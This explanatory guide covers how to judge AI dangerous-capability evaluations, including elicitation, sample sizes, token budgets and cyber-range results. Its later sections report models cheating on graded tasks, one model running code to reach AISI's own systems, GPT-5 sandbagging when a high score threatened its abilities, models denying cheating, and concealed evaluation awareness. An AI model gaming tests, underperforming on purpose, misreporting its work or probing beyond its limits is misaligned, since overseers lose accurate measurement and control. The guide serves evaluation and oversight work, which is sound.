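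Expert predictions of how a model will do on a realistic test are evidently no substitute for running the test. AISI spent five months building the network and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The specialists who forecast the laboratory trial overestimated AI, expecting it to raise completion from 12% to 27%.

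The conditions of the test determine what anyone can claim from it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives most of them:

| Condition | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Every completed run succeeded | The models can do this reliably on this network | How often they would succeed on others |
| Nobody planted a way in | The models can find weaknesses that the builders did not intend | Whether a given company has similar weaknesses |
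| Safeguards were off | What the models are capable of | What a user of the public versions could get them to do |
| No security team was on duty | The models can overcome automated protections | Whether they could avoid or outpace people who were watching |
| A setup error gave extra starting access | The models can take over from a position inside the network | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
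| The network was small and used no cloud services | The result applies to networks of that type | How the models would do against a typical modern company |
| No human attacker took part | The models can work alone | How much they would help a criminal |

In the first row, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% (95% confidence interval), which is still very high for an attack that costs $168.

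Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for a test of capability, and it limits the results only for readers who want to know about the public product. The extra access is a more serious limitation, because it was a mistake and meant the models didn't have to carry out part of the attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the models still had no login credentials, but that AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise". AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

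The absence of defenders probably matters most for claims about real attacks, because a competent security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour run. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or show that it could evade a capable security team. He also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. These caveats therefore offer little reassurance to a company with weaker protections and nobody watching at night.

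The result bears most directly on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can meet in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to the second, since the models received only a goal and developed new techniques, but it falls short on "from start to finish" because they had extra access. It is less informative about the first because it is a single simulated network rather than many real systems.

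To judge that kind of breadth, a reader needs a test with many targets. The security company Irregular ran one on GPT-6 Astra, using challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model therefore succeeded on 100% of one test and 38% of another, which is consistent with it now being very good at some attacks and still failing at most of the hard ones.

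## Judge whether the model was given a fair chance

A badly run test usually makes a model look safer than it is. If a model fails to break into a practice network, the testers know only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it, whereas a success shows that it can. Real users may do better because they have months to experiment after a release and share what works, while a safety team may have only weeks. Weak elicitation therefore undermines rule-out evidence most, since a developer can mistake its own poor setup for the model's inability.

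*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". OpenAI accepted much the same point in its o1 system card, where it called its results a lower bound on potential risks. But a company needs an upper bound to show that a model is safe because it lacks an ability.

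No test gives a true upper bound on a model's capabilities, but developers can get closer to one by giving their testers advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a model that never refuses. They can also set their thresholds well below the dangerous level. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of good practices for developers, accepts weak elicitation if this safety margin is large enough, but warns that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation "can be large and unpredictable".

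The effort testers should make depends on the attacker they have in mind. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety policies partly on whether the company explained why its elicitation would match the efforts of likely attackers. They gave one policy half marks because it listed methods such as prompt engineering and tool use but did not explain why these would be enough.

### Which version the testers used

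Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Tests take time, so safety teams often start by testing a checkpoint that differs from the model the developer releases. A good report names the version used for each test, describes how it differs from the released model, and includes results from repeating the most important tests on the final version. A reader should be suspicious if a new model scores worse than its predecessor and the developer doesn't explain why.

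That happened with o1 in December 2024. According to the system card, o1 did worse than o1-preview on several tests, although users found it better. Mowshowitz pieced together why in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, on thezvi. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had written that the company ran its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon added that the tests are meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off their abilities.

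This defence makes the problem worse, because low scores from a weaker checkpoint could not rule out dangerous abilities in the stronger model that OpenAI released under the same name. The mismatch doesn't show that o1 was dangerous. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the card didn't make clear whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released models and got no substantive reply before he published.

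Other reports also mix model versions. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary of that early 2025 release, notes that Anthropic ran some of the biology evaluations on different checkpoints from the one it released. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that its trials with human participants covered "various model snapshots", but it attributed a coding result to the production model, so the coding result is better evidence about what customers received.

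Checkpoints of the same model can perform very differently. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, this difference could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A reader who sees two results for "Mythos Preview" should check the dates before treating them as results for one model.

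### Refusals, and results with and without safeguards

Suppose the model that scored 71% on the invented troubleshooting test had refused to answer a fifth of the questions, and the graders had marked every refusal as wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it would have answered 80 and got 71 of those right, or about 89%. A user who found a way around the refusals might get much better help than you would expect from the published score.

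To test capability, developers try to use a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that teaches it to refuse. A good report confirms that they did this for each test and counts any remaining refusals. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state how many samples were compromised by refusals. Vague descriptions are a warning sign. Anthropic wrote that it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk with a helpful-only model "when available", which leaves open how often that was. Meta described one set of cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models still often refused.

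The score without safeguards is only half of what a reader needs. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should also publish results for the protected model, which show whether the protections stop dangerous requests. They combine the two kinds of result as follows:

| | The protected model reliably refuses | The protected model often complies |
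|---|---|---|
| **Tests without safeguards find no dangerous ability** | Release is probably safe, perhaps even with open weights | Release may be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Tests without safeguards find a dangerous ability** | Access through the company's service may be safe if the weights are secure | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

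In reports surveyed in early 2025, few companies described both how the model performed without safeguards and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and did not report how well the safeguards worked. Google reported results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, yet it let customers fine-tune the model without restricting the data, so customers could easily have trained the refusals away.

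In the longer paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen and colleagues tried the table on four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely trigger refusals. They turned these into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky.

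The example is more useful for explaining the method than for measuring the models. Bowen and colleagues say that their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, are arbitrary. With only 39 requests, a model that complied with 15% could easily have a true compliance rate above 20%. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell below both cut-offs, might be safe even with open weights. A multiple-choice test in one branch of science is far too little evidence for that.

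A reader usually needs to see evidence about both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. For a single release, one convincing argument would be enough, either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards work. But few leading models still fail the biology tests, and no one can try every attack on the safeguards, so both arguments are usually incomplete. Bowen and colleagues add that companies need both results to plan for later models and for the worst case.

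### Prompts, training and tools

The best-known case of weak elicitation is Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a suite of security tests. In some of the tests, a model received the whole source code of a program with a flaw in how it handles memory, and had to supply an input that would exploit the flaw. The model could not run the program and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they weren't "likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

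Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests with a harness they called Naptime. Their harness let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an attack had worked. On one class of tests, called buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 5% in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand got these results:

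| Setup | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Naptime | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The often-cited increase from 5% to 100% combines the effects of better tools and more attempts. The tools mattered more. With them, the model scored 71% in a single try, while 20 tries with the old prompt raised its score to only 20%, all from partial solutions.

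The harness did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, which scored 21% after 20 tries with Naptime and 19% without it. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to chain several tools together. A developer that tried a harness on an old model and saw no benefit should therefore try it again on a new one.

One sentence in a prompt can also change a score greatly. Neither Meta's prompt nor the first Naptime prompt mentioned that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added this instruction, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 tries rose from 26% to as high as 72%. A good report therefore says how the testers developed their prompts, whether the model could reason before answering, and whether they read its failed attempts and made changes.

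Glazunov and Brand thought AI tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work, and they did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Meta may therefore have been right about the models of 2024, but its tests gave it no good reason to think so. In its next suite, CyberSecEval 3, Meta acknowledged the missing elicitation but didn't add it.

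Meta was an extreme case, but companies with better reputations have left things out too. In autumn 2024, Anthropic said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card mentions "various tools" without listing them, and discloses that the model had no search or DNA software for one set of laboratory questions. That omission would have been serious on a test that Anthropic still relied on, but it did little harm here because the company already considered those questions too easy for the results to rule anything out.

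Some failures have nothing to do with the ability a test is meant to measure. When METR tested a pre-release version of o1 as an agent, it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks and 28 of those failures are spurious. If the testers could fix the cause of half the spurious failures and the model then passed those tasks, its score would rise from 60% to 74%. METR defined "spurious" broadly, and a few small changes would not have fixed every such failure. But if a report doesn't give the number of spurious failures, readers can't estimate how much a better setup would help.

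Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further) on tasks similar to the test. OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. It matters most for open-weight models because attackers can fine-tune them too. For a closed model, a reader should check whether customers can fine-tune it. If they can, a test that used only prompts has left out something an attacker could do.

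Newer models work on tasks for hours, so the harness also has to manage their memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack soon exceeds the limit. The harness can replace earlier parts of the record with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction, so a harness without it would have understated what the model could do. The choice of harness can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on speeding up a piece of code.

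A reader should therefore look for the harness's name, what tools it has, how it manages memory and why the developer chose it. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to have it. That is a sensible minimum for any developer, because if customers can buy a better harness than the safety team used, the results don't show what customers can do with the model.

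### How many attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try at a task, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 10% success rate, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries |
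|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |

This formula works for a single task with a known success rate, but not for a published average, because some tasks are harder than others. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest will still score 10% after a hundred tries. The Naptime results include a milder example. On a corrected version of Meta's harder memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% in one try. The formula would give 98% for ten tries, but the model reached only 51%, and 55% after twenty. To know how a model does on a whole test when given several tries, readers need the developer to publish that result.

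The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score for the same model, allowing several attempts, and got about 0.72. He doesn't say how many attempts the new figure allowed, but if the score were a simple success rate, about eight independent attempts would account for the increase.

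Whether a model should get one attempt or many depends on the threat. Repeated attempts make sense when failing has few consequences and success is easy to recognize. An attacker who looks for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can let a model fail a thousand times, and a working attack is obvious. AI research is often similar, since a researcher can run ten versions of a training program and keep the fastest.

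The calculation changes if failed attempts set the attacker back. Repeated failures inside a company's network may alert its security team. A novice who gets ten protocols from a model may need weeks in a laboratory to tell which one works. Then a score that counts the best of ten answers overstates how much the model helps the novice, unless the novice has an expert to choose among them.

Feedback during the test raises the same issue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit answers up to 999 times. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was right, and in the other they learned only that it had been saved. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark in the comparison, but feedback helped most on a test of expert knowledge and a test of software engineering. A programmer can often get such feedback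 by running the code, but a person with a hard question about a pathogen usually can't. A reader should therefore ask whether a real attacker would have the same help.

Even if an attacker would get only one chance, results for several tries can give an early warning. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved". Stein-Perlman agrees with that reasoning and criticizes both Anthropic and OpenAI for later giving models one attempt on AI research tasks. In its biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic generated several answers and selected the best. That method seems better suited to AI research tasks, because it is usually easier to pick the best of ten programs than the best of ten biology answers.

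A good report gives the success rate for one try and for several, states how many tries there were, and explains who or what chose the best result. If a threshold is set for ten tries but the score comes from one, the comparison makes the model look safer than it is.

### How much computing budget

Testers normally stop a model after a certain number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. They may also limit its time, spending or number of steps. Until recently a larger limit made little difference, because models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, dates the change to about November 2025. Newer models benefited from limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

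OpenAI's playbook gives the example of a gain of "up to 59%" on network attacks when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million. The figure comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models. It appears to be a relative increase, not 59 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of 32 steps at the smaller budget, and a 59% increase would bring this to about 15.6, which fits the average of 16 that AISI has published elsewhere for the model. The study found no plateau, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get the gain.

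A score that is still rising at the largest token budget tested is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, a model might solve 30 of 100 tasks after 10 million tokens, 36 after 50 million and 40 after 100 million, when the testers stop it. More tokens wouldn't undo the 40 successes and would probably add to them.

A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit, a cap on steps or poor memory management can also flatten it. They also found that extra computing helps much less in some subjects than in others, and that going beyond the usual budget did not help on a set of medical conversations. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and cybersecurity. A reader shouldn't assume that a low score on biology questions would rise in the same way.

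A small token budget also cuts off long, hard tasks while leaving enough for short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A company that gave its model 2 million tokens for such an attack would have learned almost nothing from the model's failure.

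The token budget can greatly change summary figures. AISI estimates how long a task can take an expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models it had tested, this estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI still uses the smaller budget to compare models over time, and acknowledges that it understates their abilities. That is reasonable for a comparison, but a developer could not use the same figure to show that a model cannot do longer tasks.

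Larger token budgets are not very expensive. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. If such a run succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker would spend about $200 per success. OpenAI recommends that reports include this expected cost, because a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. The cost per success is usually lowest at a medium budget, because very short runs rarely succeed and very long ones waste money after the model has made a fatal mistake.

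A good report states every limit on tokens, steps, time and money, and plots the score against the budget or at least gives the score at two or three budgets. It's a bad sign if many runs end at the limit, since some might have succeeded with a larger budget. AISI and Irregular suggest that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

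### What an outsider can check

Many reports omit most of these details, but a reader can still look for indirect evidence. The most useful check is to compare the developer's score on a public benchmark with the best score anyone has reported for the same model. If the developer's score is much lower, weak elicitation may also have lowered the model's scores on the developer's private tests.

Stein-Perlman found such a gap in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had used part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. The new model scored 0.24 and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), scored 0.21. But METR had earlier got 0.51 from that predecessor on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result for the same model, and ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

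Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in internal infrastructure, and said it aimed to reduce those differences in a later release. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but grants that there may have been a good reason. Nobody outside can tell how much of the gap came from the harness, the time allowed or how each organization combined repeated runs. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, the model had eight hours for each task, and a shorter limit could lower a score considerably. If METR reported the best of several runs and Anthropic an average, that would also account for part of the gap. Anthropic could have explained the gap with a paragraph about its setup. Without one, the 0.24 is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far from expert level.

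The comparison works only if the model version, the tasks and the number of attempts are the same. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, used at most 100 tasks from each public benchmark, and caution that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. Even closely matching scores are only mildly reassuring. They show that the company can get strong results on a popular coding test, but the team that tests for biological risk may have had less time or a worse harness.

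*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a version of this check for companies that want to keep their harness secret. They could run the same model in the best open-source harness and publish both scores. If the secret harness scores at least as high, readers know that it's no worse than what anyone can download.

Readers can make several other comparisons with public documents:

- **The launch announcement.** If the company advertises a higher score on the same benchmark than it gives in the safety report, it knew of a better setup and didn't use it for the safety tests.
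- **The length of the task.** If an expert needs a day and the model had a million tokens, its failure means little.
- **The previous model.** A lower score for a model that users find clearly better suggests refusals, an early checkpoint or a broken harness. Deliberate underperformance is also possible, though harder to establish.
- **Results after release.** Outside researchers and customers often get more out of a model within weeks. If they do, the company should update its report, and a reader should trust its next "unable to" claim less if it doesn't.

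## Judge whether the score can be trusted

A score can be misleading even when the model had good tools, plenty of attempts and a large budget. The model may have been lucky, found the answers or held back on purpose, or some of the questions may have been faulty. Luck is the easiest to check, because it takes only a calculator and two numbers from the report.

### The margin for chance

A test contains a small sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model scores a fraction *p* on *n* questions, a rough 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

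On the 41 questions of Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview scored 39.4%. The standard error is the square root of 0.394 × 0.606 / 41, or about 0.076. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 54%. The experts' 60% and the 20% expected from guessing both lie outside it, so the model was probably worse than the experts and better than chance. The score is too imprecise to show much more than that, and the experts' average has its own margin of error.

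The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails ten attempts out of ten, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that success was impossible. A better method is to find the highest success rate that would still produce ten failures in a row 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives about 26%.

| Independent tries, all failed | The true success rate could still be |
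|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 shows why this matters. The model completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.4 never completed it. The card doesn't give the number of attempts for GPT-5.4. If it was also ten, the older model could be just as good at the task. (A later account of what appears to be the same test gave GPT-5.5 two successes in ten, a difference that chance easily explains.)

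Readers can sometimes work out details that a report omits. The same card gives AISI's results on expert-level cyber tasks, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in five tries. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% ± 12.9 points and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% ± 19.8. These percentages equal 19 and 15 out of 21, and the margins are close to what the formula gives for 21 tasks, so GPT-5.5's lead is four tasks. GPT-5.5's interval also extends above 100%, another sign that the formula doesn't suit extreme scores.

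Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, though. Suppose an old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a new one gets 69 of the same 100. The intervals overlap a good deal. But suppose the new model solved 12 questions the old one missed and missed only 3 the old one solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, which OpenAI uses in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant to mark which changes in safety scores are significant. An outsider can't run the test without results for each question.

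### More questions or more runs

Developers often run the same questions several times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the model's answers, but it can't show how the model would do on other questions.

Results from METR suggest that the choice of questions matters more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results varied on the rest. Suppose a model shows the same pattern on a test of 41 questions, and gets the variable ones right half the time. Its expected score is 50%, and the margin depends on the design of the test:

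| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 41 questions, one run each | ±15 points |
| 41 questions, ten runs each | ±13 points |
| 410 questions, one run each | ±5 points |

A developer that ran 41 questions ten times and treated the results as 410 independent answers would publish a margin of error of 5 points when it should be 13. The margin would be about 3 points if the claim were only about those 41 questions, but the concern is how well the model can answer other questions like them.

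To work out either margin, a reader needs the number of questions, the number of runs for each, and how results varied across both. Publishing the success rate for each numbered question would be enough, without revealing the questions' content. A score such as "71% ± 3" is not much use unless the developer explains which kind of variation the 3 covers.

Similar questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. METR's suite has about 230 tasks from only about 80 families. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To get an interval for this estimate, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. The interval can be very wide. In a January post about the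 limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Even an interval like that accounts only for random variation. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also estimates that only 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so the human times it compares models with are uncertain too. Few developers examine their own numbers this closely in public, and a narrow interval from a developer that hasn't done so deserves less trust than METR's wide ones.

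### Credit for shortcuts

Most tests of long tasks use a program to check the result. A model can sometimes pass this check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might find the expected answer in a hidden file or exploit a bug in the scoring.

Reward hacking can substantially inflate a score. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those, according to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators.

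METR usually runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Changing a few scores can halve the estimate because METR infers a time horizon from a fitted curve and can't observe it directly. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β), where *h* is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. For a strong model, the curve's position therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks.

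OpenAI gives the two GPT-5.4 estimates without intervals. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so the treatment of reward hacking shifted this result about as much as chance could have.

Two months later the problem was far worse. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) published three estimates of its time horizon:

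| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and very little on the test that was supposed to provide the evidence.

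METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's abilities, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. The method is sensible for measuring how impressive a model is, since it gives no credit for work the model didn't do, but it isn't the cautious choice for a safety claim. A developer that wants to rule out a capability should repeat those tasks with the shortcut closed, or at least publish the score with cheating counted as failure and again with it counted as success.

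Cheating is common enough that a report on long tasks should always mention it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. AISI used another model to search the records for cheating, checked that model against examples people had found, and warns that its counts of attempted cheating are lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat.

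Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this work. When AISI asked models about their behavior, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In a good report, the evaluators state how many runs they flagged, how many they confirmed and what they did with the scores.

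### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model had access to the answers, either in its training data or by being able to look them up during the test. Public benchmarks are the most at risk. Evaluators can reduce the risk by writing new questions, keeping them private and turning off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy. They can also check whether the model can recite details of a task before starting it.

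Another check is to compare scores on public and private questions, though the result can be hard to interpret. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving these out changed the time horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had.

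Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar tasks elsewhere. METR concludes that the high scores are probably genuine and that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. That seems reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's word. A gap between public and private scores gives an outsider reason to ask about contamination, but doesn't prove it.

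Contamination raises scores, so it does little to weaken a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A failure is more convincing if the model had already seen the answers. Contamination matters more when a developer uses it to dismiss a worrying score. To support that explanation, the report should give the date the questions became public, the end date of the training data and the model's score on fresh questions of similar difficulty.

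### Faulty questions

Some questions have a wrong answer key, leave out necessary information or depend on a missing file. These faults usually lower a model's score, and on a small test a few can reverse a conclusion.

In the invented troubleshooting test, the model got 22 of 31 questions right, or 71%, and the company's threshold was 75%. Suppose a virologist reads the nine wrong answers and finds that the key is wrong for two of them. The model now has 24 right answers, or 77%, and is over the threshold. (The virologist should check the other 22 questions too, since a faulty key can also give credit for a wrong answer.)

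Faults can also make a test easier, as the setup error in Zero Energy did. In another AISI cyber test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A results table would have recorded only a failure, but the model's actions showed much more about its cyber abilities and its respect for limits than the score did.

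Evaluators find faulty questions by having experts answer them independently, confirming that a known solution works, and examining any question that every model fails. They should report how many questions they removed or corrected, and whether they did so before seeing the scores. A developer that looks for faults only in the questions its model got right will lower the score, perhaps without meaning to.

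### Holding back

Sandbagging is harder to detect than the other problems because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. Like weak elicitation, it mainly undermines rule-out evidence, since a model can't pass a hard test by underperforming.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a failure on the easy test reduced a reader's belief that the model is dangerous from 30% to 4%, assuming a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time. If there is a one in five chance that a dangerous model would fail deliberately, it passes 76% of the time, and a failure reduces the belief only to 17%. Allowing for deliberate failure changes the belief after a pass much less, from 45% to 39%.

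A model can sandbag strategically only if it recognizes the test, so researchers also measure evaluation awareness. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Awareness alone doesn't imply sandbagging, just as most students who know they are taking an exam still try to do well.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or score low on purpose. The model learned from the test materials that a high score might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. In the main test, this gave it an incentive to score below 50%. It scored 99.6%, and 100% on two other sets of questions. This was an improvement on GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did sandbag in such a situation.

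But in 52% of the samples from the main test, GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%. In some samples, the model explicitly called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation. It may have answered honestly because it suspected a test, in which case it might behave differently if it believed the incentive was real. Still, a score of 99.6% means that it also answered almost every question correctly in the samples with no such signs. This is decent evidence against sandbagging, unless the model was often suspicious without writing it down.

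A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning about the later GPT-5.6 Sol that less spoken awareness "could mean that this awareness is less visible to evaluators". A falling rate of stated awareness in a system card is therefore not necessarily good news. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the same model's open cheating, but said it might worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

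For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the dangerous-capability tests themselves. It took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unusually low effort. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for general concern. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. Staff also investigated sharp drops in test scores during training and found no problem.

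If 1,000 random transcripts contain no cases of sandbagging, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but that limit applies only to sandbagging that the grader would notice. Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging without any written sign "could easily go undetected" (in the card, quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi). So finding no cases makes crude sandbagging unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against sandbagging by a model that can hide it.

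When OpenAI's researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without being detected, as the company acknowledges in its safety overview. The system card adds that if the model covertly tried to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. This doesn't show that the model sandbagged on its own initiative, but it means that OpenAI can't use the absence of visible sandbagging as strong evidence that a low score is genuine.

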